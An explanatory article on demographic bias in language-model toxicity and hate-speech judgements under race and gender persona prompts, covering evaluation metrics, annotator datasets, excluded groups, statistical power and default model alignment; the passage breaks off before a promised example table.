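# Demographic bias when language models judge toxic content under race and gender personas

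## What persona prompts are and how their errors are counted

Companies have long divided content moderation, the work of deciding which posts break a website's or app's rules, between human reviewers and software. They now give a growing share to large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions. A persona prompt tells the model to judge a post as a person with a stated identity would, for example a Black woman or an Asian man. Researchers write such prompts because people disagree about which posts are toxic, partly along lines of race and gender. Demographic bias means that the model's judgements fit some identities better than others, or protect some groups more than others.

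### From a rule and a post to a label

A language model needs both the rule and the post to moderate content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that read a developer's written policy together with the content and return a conclusion with their reasoning. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* explains how its package for programmers sets this up. The policy becomes the system message, the standing instruction that comes before any other text, and an extra line makes the model end its reply with either VIOLATION or SAFE.

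Older classifiers infer the line between safe and unsafe posts from thousands of examples that people have sorted, without being given the rule. Some produce a score instead of a verdict. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, returns the percentage likelihood that someone will perceive a text as toxic, according to its *Using machine learning to reduce toxicity online*. Someone then has to decide what score is too high. The forum software Discourse has a Perspective plugin whose default thresholds its makers call "reasonably high", and forum administrators can change them. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

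Language models make personas possible because they take their whole task as text. Anyone who can edit the instruction can add a line saying who is judging, whereas older classifiers have no input for an identity.

### Toxic, offensive, hateful

Studies of persona prompts use three terms for what the model should detect, each with a different meaning. Perspective API's makers define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. It need not mention any group. Hate speech is narrower. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) quotes UNESCO's definition, which covers attacks on people for their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another identity factor. By these definitions, "You are an idiot" is toxic but not hateful, while an argument that one ethnic group is stupid by nature is hateful even when it is politely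 worded.

Offensiveness falls somewhere in between, and researchers define it differently. Atil, Passonneau and Mehrabi (2026), in *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling*, define it as the rudeness, disrespect or toxicity of a post, and use "toxic" and "offensive" for the same yes-or-no decision. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) treats toxicity and offensiveness as separate tasks. Prompts with one to three demographic attributes brought four of five models closer to human labels on toxicity, but mostly failed to help on offensiveness. A finding about one term therefore needs checking before it is applied to another.

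### One post, two prompts

The table gives two prompts for an invented post, "Women drivers should come with a warning label." Both are simplified and modelled on the prompts of Atil and colleagues.

| Default prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|
| You are an expert in language. A post is offensive if it is rude, disrespectful or toxic. Is this post offensive? | A post is offensive if it is rude, disrespectful or toxic. Imagine that you are a Black woman reading this post. Is it offensive? |

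The default prompt states the task without assigning an identity. The persona prompt adds an identity and keeps the task and the post the same. If the answer changes from no to yes, the identity may be the cause, but the change alone doesn't prove it.

That conclusion needs some care, because the two prompts differ in more than the identity. In the original wording too, the default prompt casts the model as an expert in linguistic analysis, while the persona prompt asks how the named person would feel. An expert's verdict and a reader's feeling could differ even if the reader had no stated race or gender. There is a second oddity. The definition that Atil and colleagues put into both prompts also asks whether a post could offend anyone at all, and a model that took this literally would give the same answer under every persona. *When Does Demographic Information Help* (2026), a study of hate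 speech detection, uses a closer pair. Both versions define hate speech and ask for a 0 or a 1, and the demographic version adds a line headed "Personal background" with the annotator's attributes. (An annotator is a person who labels posts for a dataset.)

One motive for using persona prompts is to save money. A researcher who wants to know how Native American men would rate ten thousand posts has to recruit them, pay them, and expose them to the posts, many of them vile. A persona prompt replaces this with a line of text. The simulated labels are a useful substitute only if they resemble those that the recruited people would have given, and there is reason to doubt that they do. Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, tested three models and found that the simulated personas did not align with their real counterparts.

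The other motive is that a majority label can hide how a minority group judged a post. Suppose that ten annotators read a post, and the three who object to it are the only three Black annotators. A majority vote labels the post "not toxic" and leaves no record of their objection. Atil and colleagues argue that a model should approximate how different groups would judge the same post instead of predicting one majority answer. Some moderators seem to want something similar. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, describes a test of "jury learning", a system that predicts the verdict of a panel whose make-up the user chooses. Eighteen people who moderate forums on sites such as Reddit and Discord each chose the gender, race and politics of a 12-person jury. Their juries had nearly three times as many non-white members as the implicit jury of all the annotators, and the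 moderators said they had taken special care to include groups that the offensive comments targeted.

The standard of success depends on the motive. High agreement across all posts may be enough if the goal is cheap labels. If the goal is to recover hidden views, the relevant measure is agreement on the posts where the group departs from the majority. A persona that reproduced the majority's answer could score well overall but would be useless for this second goal.

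### What "bias" refers to

The word covers at least three different findings in this literature, and a model can show any one of them without the others.

A persona may match its own group's labels less well than other personas match theirs. Atil and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, and measured an F1 score (a measure of fit from 0 to 1, worked through below) of 0.71 under the prompt for a Black woman and 0.84 under the prompt for a Native man. The model was therefore a poorer stand-in for Black women than for Native men.

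**Unequal strictness** means that a model flags more posts under one persona than under another. The University of Queensland (2026) reported this for political personas, which shifted the model's threshold for detecting harmful content. Unequal strictness is not an error in itself, because if the women of some group find more posts offensive than the men do, a persona for those women should flag more. The term also doesn't cover a model that is too strict under every persona alike. Yang and colleagues found that models had a strong tendency to over-flag whatever the persona.

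Errors may depend on whom a post attacks or on its author's dialect, even when the prompt contains no persona. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania ran identical hate speech through seven moderation models. The models disagreed about what to flag, and they disagreed more for some demographic groups than for others. Atil and colleagues cite earlier research in which insensitivity to African-American English produced racial bias in both human annotations and the classifiers trained on them.

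A model's strictness can depend on the persona and the target together. In the Queensland study, larger models given a left-wing or right-wing persona were more sensitive to hate against that persona's own side. An average over all posts would miss most of this effect.

### A hundred posts, counted

Researchers count a model's errors by comparing its answers with reference labels, the human judgements treated as correct. In an invented example, people label 100 posts and call 50 of them toxic. A model then judges all 100 posts under persona A and again under persona B.

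| | Persona A | Persona B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts flagged | 46 | 34 |
| Toxic posts missed | 4 | 16 |
| Non-toxic posts flagged | 16 | 4 |
| Non-toxic posts left alone | 34 | 46 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 32% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 8% | 32% |
| Precision | 74% | 89% |
| Recall | 92% | 68% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it is the same for both personas. The false positive rate is the share of non-toxic posts that the model flags, which is 16 of 50 under persona A and 4 of 50 under persona B. The false negative rate is the share of toxic posts that the model misses, which is 4 of 50 under persona A and 16 of 50 under persona B. Someone who saw only the accuracy would think the personas were equivalent, although the model wrongly flags more posts under persona A and misses more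 toxic posts under persona B.

Precision asks how far a flag can be trusted. Under persona A the model raises 62 flags and 46 of them are right, which gives 74%. Recall is the share of toxic posts that it catches, so it always equals 100% minus the false negative rate. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a high F1 requires both to be high. F1 also ignores non-toxic posts that the model correctly labels as non-toxic, which is why persona A scores slightly higher here despite equal accuracy.

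Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement that two unrelated sets of labels would reach by luck, then

kappa = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Under persona A, the model flags 62% of posts, while 50% are toxic according to the reference labels. By chance, the two would agree on "toxic" 0.62 × 0.50 = 31% of the time and on "not toxic" 0.38 × 0.50 = 19% of the time, so *e* is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. Kappa is also 0.60 under persona B. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, neither kappa nor accuracy shows that the model flags too many posts under persona A and too few under persona B.

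Prevalence, the share of posts that the reference labels call toxic, can also distort comparisons between personas. It is 50% in the table. If only 25 of the 100 posts were toxic and both personas' error rates stayed the same, the model would catch 23 toxic posts and wrongly flag 24 others under persona A, for an F1 of 0.64. Under persona B it would catch 17 and wrongly flag 6, for an F1 of 0.71. Persona B would then have the higher F1, whereas persona A has the higher F1 at 50% prevalence.

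Researchers usually score each persona against the labels of its own group, and groups differ in how much they call offensive. In the data of Atil and colleagues, the share of posts labelled offensive ranges from 37% for Asian men to 65% for Hispanic women. A filter that flagged every post would have an F1 of about 0.54 against the Asian men's labels and 0.79 against the Hispanic women's, with a kappa of zero for both. A gap in F1 between two personas may therefore come partly from the labels, so false positive and false negative rates are a better guide to the model's behavior.

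### What each error costs

A false positive takes down speech that broke no rule. Members of a group sometimes reclaim the slurs used against them, and moderation handles this badly. Boicel describes how Instagram removed a post that showed slurs against Arab LGBTQI+ people, although the person who posted it did not intend to stir up hatred against their own community. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported that Meta's systems were also deleting entire Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only to more AI.

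A false negative leaves abuse where its target can read it. Perspective API's makers say this drives people out of the conversation and forces already marginalized people offline. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a trade-off between missing violations when enforcement is too narrow and punishing too many people by mistake when it is too broad. No formula determines which is worse, but if personas A and B stood for two races, choosing between them would mean choosing whether wrongly silenced authors or unprotected targets bear more of the harm.

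Toxic posts are also much rarer on platforms than in research datasets, so an error rate that looks tolerable on a balanced test set can produce mostly wrong flags in use. In the same report, Meta puts the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08%. If we round this to 0.1%, 100,000 posts would include 100 toxic ones. The model under persona B, the cautious one, would catch 68 of them and wrongly flag 7,992 other posts, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. A company can reduce this problem by using a fast, crude filter to choose which posts the more accurate model checks, as OpenAI does internally.

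### Who moderates with language models now

Meta has disclosed the most. In May 2025 it said that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, and that it used them to clear harmless posts from reviewers' queues. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta said it would move to such models over the next few years and published its precision for the first time. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the first half of 2026. These are global averages, which can hide a much higher rate of wrongful removals for a particular group.

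Meta (2026) said in March that it would rely less on outside contractors as its new AI systems took over, and that it was testing the systems to guard against bias. By June, language models had replaced half of all human review requests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which drew on Financial Times reporting. In Meta's internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. Critics inside the company said that the models were blocking harmless content and that Meta lacked adequate ways to measure their performance, which Meta disputes.

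Others are making similar changes on a smaller scale. *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in August that Reddit had widened a test of an AI-powered Rules Hub for its forum moderators. OpenAI uses an internal model related to gpt-oss-safeguard to check what its own products generate, but acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board lists inherent bias and trouble with sarcasm and coded language among the known risks, and asks the public how to test and audit these systems.

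None of these companies says that it asks a model to judge as a member of a race or gender. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and OpenAI rewarded its internal model for matching the judgements of human experts. Both companies look for one correct reading of a policy, whereas persona research assumes there may be several. The closest to a practical use is the Undersight Board, a prototype that would use simulated personas to test moderation rules on different communities before a platform adopts them. As far as the public record shows, persona prompting for toxicity is therefore a research method, although a developer who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard can write any policy, including one that begins with an identity.

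## Whose labels count as correct, and which groups are missing

Researchers can score a persona only against labels from real people whose race, gender or other attributes they know, and such labels are scarce. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) cites a review of 63 offensive-language datasets, only 12 of which gave detailed information about their annotators. Persona studies therefore keep using the same few datasets, and their findings barely cover the groups that are rare in them.

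### The datasets and their annotators

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) collects 44,671 English posts from Reddit, Twitter and extremist sites such as Stormfront. Three workers from the US or Canada labelled each post through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and could optionally give some demographic details. The workers were 55% women, 42% men and under 1% non-binary; 82% were White, and Asian, Black and Hispanic workers made up 4% each. Atil and colleagues test their personas on this dataset.

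Sap and colleagues asked workers whether a post could offend anyone, not whether it offended them personally, because this wording had caught more offensive posts in earlier work. A Black woman's label in this dataset therefore reflects her estimate of other people's reactions as well as her own, which may explain some of the mismatch with a model given her persona and told to imagine her feelings.

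The Measuring Hate Speech dataset has far more annotators. In it, 8,472 Americans on Mechanical Turk labelled 39,565 comments from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025, *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*). Each annotator judged about 17 comments as hate, not hate or "maybe", and each comment received about 3.5 labels on average. The dataset records eight attributes of the annotators, including religion, sexuality and political ideology, but not disability, even though some of the comments attack people for being disabled. *From Self to Other* (Piot and Parapar, 2026) uses this dataset for its personas.

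For the offensiveness part of their dataset, POPQUORN, Pei and Jurgens recruited 262 people through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. Prolific matched the sample to the US population by sex, age and race. Each participant rated 50 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive), and the 1,500 comments received an average of 8.7 ratings each. Pei and Jurgens favoured borderline comments, where they expected an annotator's background to matter most. Groups' ratings may therefore differ more in POPQUORN than they would on everyday comments.

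DEMO, a 2025 collection, merges five older datasets and sorts their annotators by gender, age, race and education. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) uses three of its tasks, with 971 annotators in all. The offensiveness task is POPQUORN's, so DEMO and POPQUORN results on offensiveness come from the same few hundred people and cannot independently confirm each other.

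GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote ToxiGen's toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups, so the dataset contains no real posts. Mechanical Turk workers supplied 27,450 annotations. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,200 of these statements, about 200 for each of six groups.

### Right by whose standard

Atil and colleagues compare each persona's answers with labels from its own group, so an answer under "Black woman" counts as correct when it matches a Black woman's label. Gajewska and colleagues compare every persona's answers with ToxiGen's crowd labels. Suppose a statement contains a coded insult that Jewish readers would recognise but most crowd workers would miss. If a model flagged it under a Jewish persona, the flag would be correct against Jewish annotators' labels but a false positive against the crowd's. A study with crowd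 labels can therefore show whether a persona's answers agree with the crowd, but not whether they match the judgments of the group's members.

In part of their work, Piot and Parapar don't assume a single correct answer. They take a majority vote within each human group, then check whether two personas disagree about as often as the two groups do. Occhipinti and colleagues compare the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of the group's ratings, which preserves disagreement within the group that a majority vote would hide.

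Even when each group's own labels count as correct, groups are hard to compare, because each post in Social Bias Frames has only three labels and the groups mostly labelled different posts. Hispanic women and Asian men differed widely in how much they called offensive, but this may be partly because they received different posts. The scores of the two personas may also differ because one group's posts were harder to judge.

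### A group label is often one person's vote

A claim that Black annotators found a post offensive is usually based on one Black annotator's label. If 4% of workers are Black and posts reach workers at random, about 12% of posts with three labels will have at least one from a Black worker, and only 0.5% will have two or more. Piot and Parapar count 7,376 comments in Measuring Hate Speech with a label from at least one Black annotator. Only 213 have labels from at least two Black and two White annotators, their minimum for comparing the groups.

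POPQUORN has more ratings per comment, at 8.7, but few come from Black or Asian annotators. Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) report in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* that 13% of its annotators are Black and 8% are Asian. That averages about 1.1 ratings from Black annotators and 0.7 from Asian annotators per comment, and Occhipinti and colleagues confirm that many texts have just one rating from these groups.

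Relying on a single vote is a problem because members of the same group often disagree. Occhipinti and colleagues cite a comment that mocks old men for telling women what they can do with their bodies. Of the four women who rated it, two chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle of the scale and one chose "very offensive". If only one of them had rated it, the dataset would have recorded her answer as the women's view.

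Such disagreement limits how accurate any model can be. Let *q* be the share of a group that would call a given post offensive. Two randomly chosen members agree with each other with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². A model can do no better than to give the more common answer, which matches a randomly chosen member with a probability equal to the larger of *q* and 1 − *q*. If *A* is the average agreement between pairs over all posts, the highest possible accuracy lies between

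*A* and (1 + √(2*A* − 1)) / 2

Sap and colleagues report that pairs of workers agreed on offensiveness 76% of the time, which puts the ceiling on a model's accuracy between 76% and 86%. The ceiling would be 76% if the group were unanimous about some posts and evenly split on the rest, and 86% if every post divided the group 86 to 14. These figures are rough because the 76% describes the whole pool of workers, not any one group, and the workers could also answer "maybe". Still, 80% accuracy on such labels may be close to the best possible, and no improvement to the prompt would bring a model near 100%.

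The limit is probably lower in POPQUORN. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of annotators and corrects for chance, is 0.51 for offensiveness in Social Bias Frames and 0.29 in POPQUORN. The two questions used different scales, so the figures are only loosely comparable.

A model's best possible score can also differ between groups. If a handful of like-minded people supply all of a group's labels, those labels will be consistent and a model can learn to match them, while a larger and more varied group will look harder to imitate. This could explain part of the gap in F1 between the Native man and Black woman personas, though nobody has checked. Alipour and colleagues offer evidence that agreement among annotators matters. They tried to predict when GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash would give the same label as a human annotator. Race and gender alone explained almost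 nothing, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit in which 0 means no improvement over guessing from the average) of 0.015. Adding the difficulty of the post, the annotator's strictness and how close the annotator was to the rest of the group raised it to 0.213.

Having fewer ratings from one group can by itself make a model appear to match that group less well. Five ratings from White annotators spread over several points of the scale, so a moderate prediction will be close to some of them, but a single rating from a Black annotator gives the model only one value to match. When Occhipinti and colleagues tested for this by keeping one random rating per group for each text, the differences in how well the models matched the groups shrank.

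### Counting people

The number of labels doesn't reliably show how many people gave them. Atil and colleagues list 471 examples for the Native man persona, but not how many Native men labeled them. Giorgi and colleagues report the number of people for Measuring Hate Speech, and the table combines their figures with Piot and Parapar's count of labels. The percentages are shares within race, gender or religion, and "targets" are the groups that the comments are about or attack.

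| Group | Annotators | Labels | Share of annotators | Share of targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6,373 | 92,992 | 74.2% | 14.5% |
| Black | 791 | 12,208 | 9.2% | 33.9% |
| Native American | 154 | 1,623 | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| Middle Eastern | 51 | 589 | 0.6% | 14.0% |
| Pacific Islander | 28 | 268 | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| Non-binary | 59 | 932 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Jewish | 128 | 1,774 | 1.6% | 21.2% |
| Muslim | 56 | 848 | 0.7% | 38.3% |

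Muslims are the most frequent religious target in the dataset, but only 56 of the annotators are Muslim. The annotators are whoever works on Mechanical Turk, while hateful comments concentrate on minorities, so the data are weakest for the groups with the most at stake.

In Social Bias Frames, Atil and colleagues have 4,414 examples from Black women, but Black men did not reach the threshold of 400. Black women supplied at least eleven times as many examples, although women only slightly outnumbered men in the pool. A few very active workers are a likely explanation. If so, the labels attributed to Black women in this dataset may largely reflect the views of a few women.

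Two statistically significant differences reported for POPQUORN probably rest on very few annotators. Pei and Jurgens found that Hispanic participants rated comments 0.41 points lower than Asian participants did, the largest racial difference in their analysis, and that non-binary participants rated them 0.24 points lower than men did. Occhipinti and colleagues later removed Hispanic and non-binary annotators from the same data because there were too few of them. Their offensiveness task has 251 annotators, 11 fewer than the original 262, so the removed groups were probably tiny.

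The two decisions are hard to reconcile, and the removal looks better justified. Pei and Jurgens's model accounted for how offensive each comment was but not for how strict each person was, so it treated 50 ratings from one lenient person almost as if 50 people had given them. Social Bias Frames also shows the opposite pattern, since Hispanic women there have the highest share of offensive labels of any persona. With so few people, chance is the simpler explanation for the difference, though Hispanic Americans may really judge the two sets of comments differently.

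### How groups drop out

A group can be left out of an analysis at several stages. Annotators may never be asked about an attribute, as with disability in Measuring Hate Speech, or recruiters may reach too few members of the group. Researchers then remove groups they consider too small to analyse.

Atil and colleagues kept only combinations of race and gender with more than 400 examples. The eight that remained include no Black men, Native women or non-binary people. Occhipinti and colleagues dropped every category with too few annotators for a stable estimate, which left only Asian, Black and White men and women. This excluded Hispanic people, who are nearly a fifth of the US population, from a sample designed to represent the country. One possible reason is that the US Census has traditionally asked about Hispanic origin separately from race, so a sample can match the population by race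 and still contain few Hispanic people.

The table shows which groups four persona studies cover.

| | Atil and colleagues | Occhipinti and colleagues | Piot and Parapar | Gajewska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, included | Asian, Hispanic, White; Black women; Native men | Asian, Black, White | Black, White | Black, Mexican, White |
| Race, left out | Black men, Native women, all other races | Hispanic or Latino, all other races | Asian, Latinx, Native American, Middle Eastern, Pacific Islander | All other races |
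| Gender identity, included | Men, women | Men, women | Men, women | Men, women |
| Gender identity, left out | Non-binary people | Non-binary people | Non-binary people | Non-binary people, except within "LGBTQ" |
| Sexuality | Not covered | Not covered | Gay and straight; bisexual left out | "LGBTQ" as one group, and straight |
| Disability | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
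| Religion | Not covered | Not covered | Christian and atheist; Muslim, Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and Mormon left out | Muslim, Jewish and Catholic; all others left out |
| Language | English | English | English | English |
| Annotators | US and Canada | US, for offensiveness | Mostly US | Mechanical Turk workers |

The groups missing from the four studies overlap only partly. Atil and colleagues and Occhipinti and colleagues both combine race with gender in their personas, but only Occhipinti and colleagues include Black men. All four studies omit disabled people. ToxiGen contains statements about people with physical and mental disabilities, but Gajewska and colleagues left out both groups, along with Asian, Chinese, Latino, Middle Eastern and Native American people. All four studies use English, so we cannot learn from them how a persona would perform in Hindi or Arabic, or how an Indian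 or Egyptian annotator would have labelled the same posts.

A group missing from the study was not necessarily too small to include. Piot and Parapar say they chose the pairs of groups with the most labels, but the study compares gay with straight, even though bisexual annotators gave 11,400 labels and gay annotators gave 4,946. That choice makes sense if the aim is a sharp contrast between two groups.

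Giorgi and colleagues, who also tested personas, reported only statistically significant comparisons between groups, rather than filtering by group size. This protects against false positives, but it excludes large groups that label much as everyone else does, as well as groups with too few people to judge. "Extremely liberal" annotators were excluded even though there were 1,065 of them.

### What 330 labels can show

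A small group makes every score less certain. If a model's accuracy under a persona is *p* and the test has *n* labels, the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Atil and colleagues set aside 70% of each persona's examples for testing. The Native man persona has about 330 test examples out of 471, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of ±4.3 points. The White woman persona has about 22,500 out of 32,125, which reduces the margin to ±0.5 points. For the other six personas, the margin ranges from ±0.5 points for White men to ±1.8 for Asian women.

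Now suppose that the true accuracy is 80% for one group and 75% for another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs, in each group,

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

which gives about 1,090 test labels, or roughly 1,560 examples before the 70% split. If one of the groups is as large as White women, the smaller one needs only about 600 test labels. With 330, the chance of detecting the gap is about 55%, little better than a coin toss. Seen this way, 400 examples is a lenient threshold. A persona that only just passed it would have 280 test labels and a margin of ±4.7 points.

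Comparing two prompts for the same persona takes fewer labels, because the model judges the same posts under both prompts. Atil and colleagues use McNemar's test, which counts only the posts where one prompt was right and the other wrong. If those make up 10% to 15% of posts, about 310 to 470 test labels are enough to detect a 5-point difference. The Native man persona is therefore borderline for comparing prompts, and weaker for judging whether the model serves Native men worse than other people.

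All these calculations treat each label as independent, which understates the margin of error when one person gives many labels. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of labels by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of labels per person and *r* is how strongly one person's labels resemble each other. If ten men gave 33 labels each and *r* is a modest 0.05, the 330 labels count as about 127 independent ones, and the margin grows from ±4.3 to ±7 points. With two men, it would be about ±13. Without the number of annotators, a reader can't tell which margin applies.

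The estimates of agreement between groups have the same weakness. Piot and Parapar report a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 between White and Black annotators on their 213 shared comments. If hateful and harmless comments were about equally common, the margin of error would be roughly ±0.09. The comparisons by ideology and sexuality rest on only 96 and 102 comments. Piot and Parapar checked these by drawing random halves of each set 1,000 times, and found that the models' average agreement hardly changed. But the average over many random halves is always close to the value for the full set, so this is weak evidence that 96 different comments would have given similar results.

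### The case for cut-offs, and their cost

Studies have good reason to exclude groups with too few annotators. If a study reported that a model was 90% accurate for Pacific Islanders, readers would apply the figure to Pacific Islanders in general, when it might reflect only a few people's judgments. The conflicting results for Hispanic annotators show that this danger is real, and people tend to repeat a published number without its margin of error.

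When a study leaves out a group, it doesn't measure the model's error rate for that group, and a reader may assume there is no problem. The eight personas in Atil and colleagues' study don't include Black men, so an average over them would stay the same even if the model were much worse for Black men. Atil and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out queer gender identities and some common races, but people usually see a study's main result without its limitations section.

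Instead of dropping a small group, a study could report the group's result with its wide margin of error and the number of annotators. This would at least show that the group exists and how little anyone knows about it. Merging small groups, as Gajewska and colleagues do with "LGBTQ", keeps people in the data, but a lesbian and a transgender man may well read the same post differently. Giorgi and colleagues suggest either weighting the labels or recruiting a set number of people from each group. Weighting would make the 28 Pacific Islanders count for more in an overall average, but only recruiting more of them would add information about the group.

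Paying annotators is fairly cheap. Pei and Jurgens paid $12 an hour, and participants typically rated 50 comments in 13 minutes, or about 5 cents a label. At that rate, the 1,090 labels needed to detect a 5-point gap would cost about $57 in wages, before the platform's fees. Ten thousand labels from Native American men would cost about $520, which weakens the argument that persona prompts save money for a dataset of ordinary size. It is harder to find enough members of a small group, spread the work over many of them, and ask them to read abuse aimed at their own community.

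None of the four studies in the table collected new human labels. As late as June 2026, Piot and Parapar called Measuring Hate Speech, whose comments date from 2019, the best available dataset for their purpose, because most hate speech datasets record too little about their annotators.

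## How the model judges when no identity is named

To measure the effect of a persona prompt, researchers need to know how the model answers under the default prompt, which names no identity. Those answers already match the labels given by some demographic groups better than those given by others, although studies disagree about which groups. The model's error rate also depends on the dialect of the post, and its verdict can change depending on which group the post attacks.

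### Whose labels the default answers resemble

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, asked 484 volunteers whether 300 posts were hate speech and compared their answers with GPT-4's. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with GPT-4 was 0.39 for Asian and Asian American annotators, 0.38 for White annotators, 0.37 for Black annotators and 0.31 for Latino annotators. With 300 posts, a correlation of this size has a margin of error of about ±0.1, so a lead of 0.01 doesn't show that models match Asian Americans best on hate speech, although later papers cite it as evidence of this.

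Other studies found different patterns. According to Alipour and colleagues, Sun and colleagues found that models came closest to White people and women on POPQUORN, while Movva and colleagues found no clear demographic pattern in GPT-4's safety ratings. Across 23 open models, the best match was with White, college-educated annotators.

Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, had GPT-4o and Claude rate the 1,500 POPQUORN comments on a five-point scale. They drew three human ratings per comment at random and measured how far each was from the model's. After adjusting for individual annotators' rating habits, they found that Black annotators' ratings were further from the models' than White annotators' were, by 0.22 points for GPT-4o and 0.19 for Claude. No other racial group differed significantly from White annotators in this distance,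 nor did women differ significantly from men.

Age may matter more than race here. The distance grew by about 0.01 points for each year of an annotator's age, or roughly 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. But all the demographic attributes together explained little of the variation.

Schäfer and colleagues also looked for a default identity by checking which persona changed the answers least. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings moved by an average of 0.18 points under male personas, 0.20 under female ones and 0.29 under non-binary ones. This might mean its default is closer to a man or a woman than to a non-binary person. However, the non-binary figure comes from only 124 ratings, and irrelevant details such as a zodiac sign or a house number sometimes moved the ratings more than demographic details did. The researchers concluded that neither model had a clear default persona.

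### Five datasets and one consistent gap

Alipour and colleagues tried to explain these contradictions by running the same test on five datasets, with 219,359 annotations in total. The datasets were Social Bias Frames, Measuring Hate Speech, POPQUORN, the posts from *NLPositionality*, and Annotators with Attitudes, in which 177 people rated 626 posts that might offend Black people. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered the same questions as the human annotators. For each group, the researchers averaged the members' labels on each post, rounded the averages and correlated them with the model's ratings. The table shows the correlations for GPT-4o mini.

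| Dataset | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | – | 0.72 | – | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| *NLPositionality* | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Frames | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Both models matched White annotators better than Black annotators in all five datasets, and this was the only difference between groups that was statistically significant in every dataset. Other differences varied by dataset. The models matched Hispanic annotators better than White annotators in Social Bias Frames but worse in two other datasets. Both models matched women better in four datasets and men better in the fifth. The lead for Asian annotators in *NLPositionality* did not appear here, although the posts were the same. *Demographic (Mis)Alignment of LLMs' Perception of Offensiveness*,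 which tested three other models on three of these datasets, also found mostly non-significant differences, with some systematic ones between Black and White annotators.

The Black–White gap is less solid than it looks in the table, because its size depends on how each group's votes are combined. When Alipour and colleagues replaced the group average with a majority vote, the gap narrowed in several datasets, and in Annotators with Attitudes, Gemini matched Black annotators slightly better than White annotators (0.85 against 0.84).

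One likely reason is the effect that Occhipinti and colleagues found, in which a group with fewer ratings per post looks harder to match. We can estimate its size here. If the ratings of two people in a group correlate at *ρ*, the correlation between a model and the average of *k* ratings grows in proportion to

√(*kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*))

A POPQUORN comment has about 6.9 ratings from White annotators. If comments reach annotators at random, a comment with any ratings from Black annotators has about 1.7 of them, and a comment with any from Asian annotators has about 1.4. If we use the dataset's overall agreement of 0.29 as a rough value for *ρ*, a model that fitted all three groups equally well and scored 0.67 against White annotators would score about 0.50 against Black annotators and 0.47 against Asian annotators. The actual scores are 0.42 and 0.48. Differences in the number of ratings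 could therefore account for the whole Asian–White gap and about two thirds of the Black–White gap.

### How a confounder creates or hides a gap

A confounder, such as the difficulty of the posts, is a factor that differs between groups and affects the result separately from group membership. Suppose a model matches 90% of human labels on easy posts and 60% on hard ones, whoever the annotator is. If one group labels more hard posts, the model will seem biased against that group. The reverse can also happen, as the lower half of this invented example shows.

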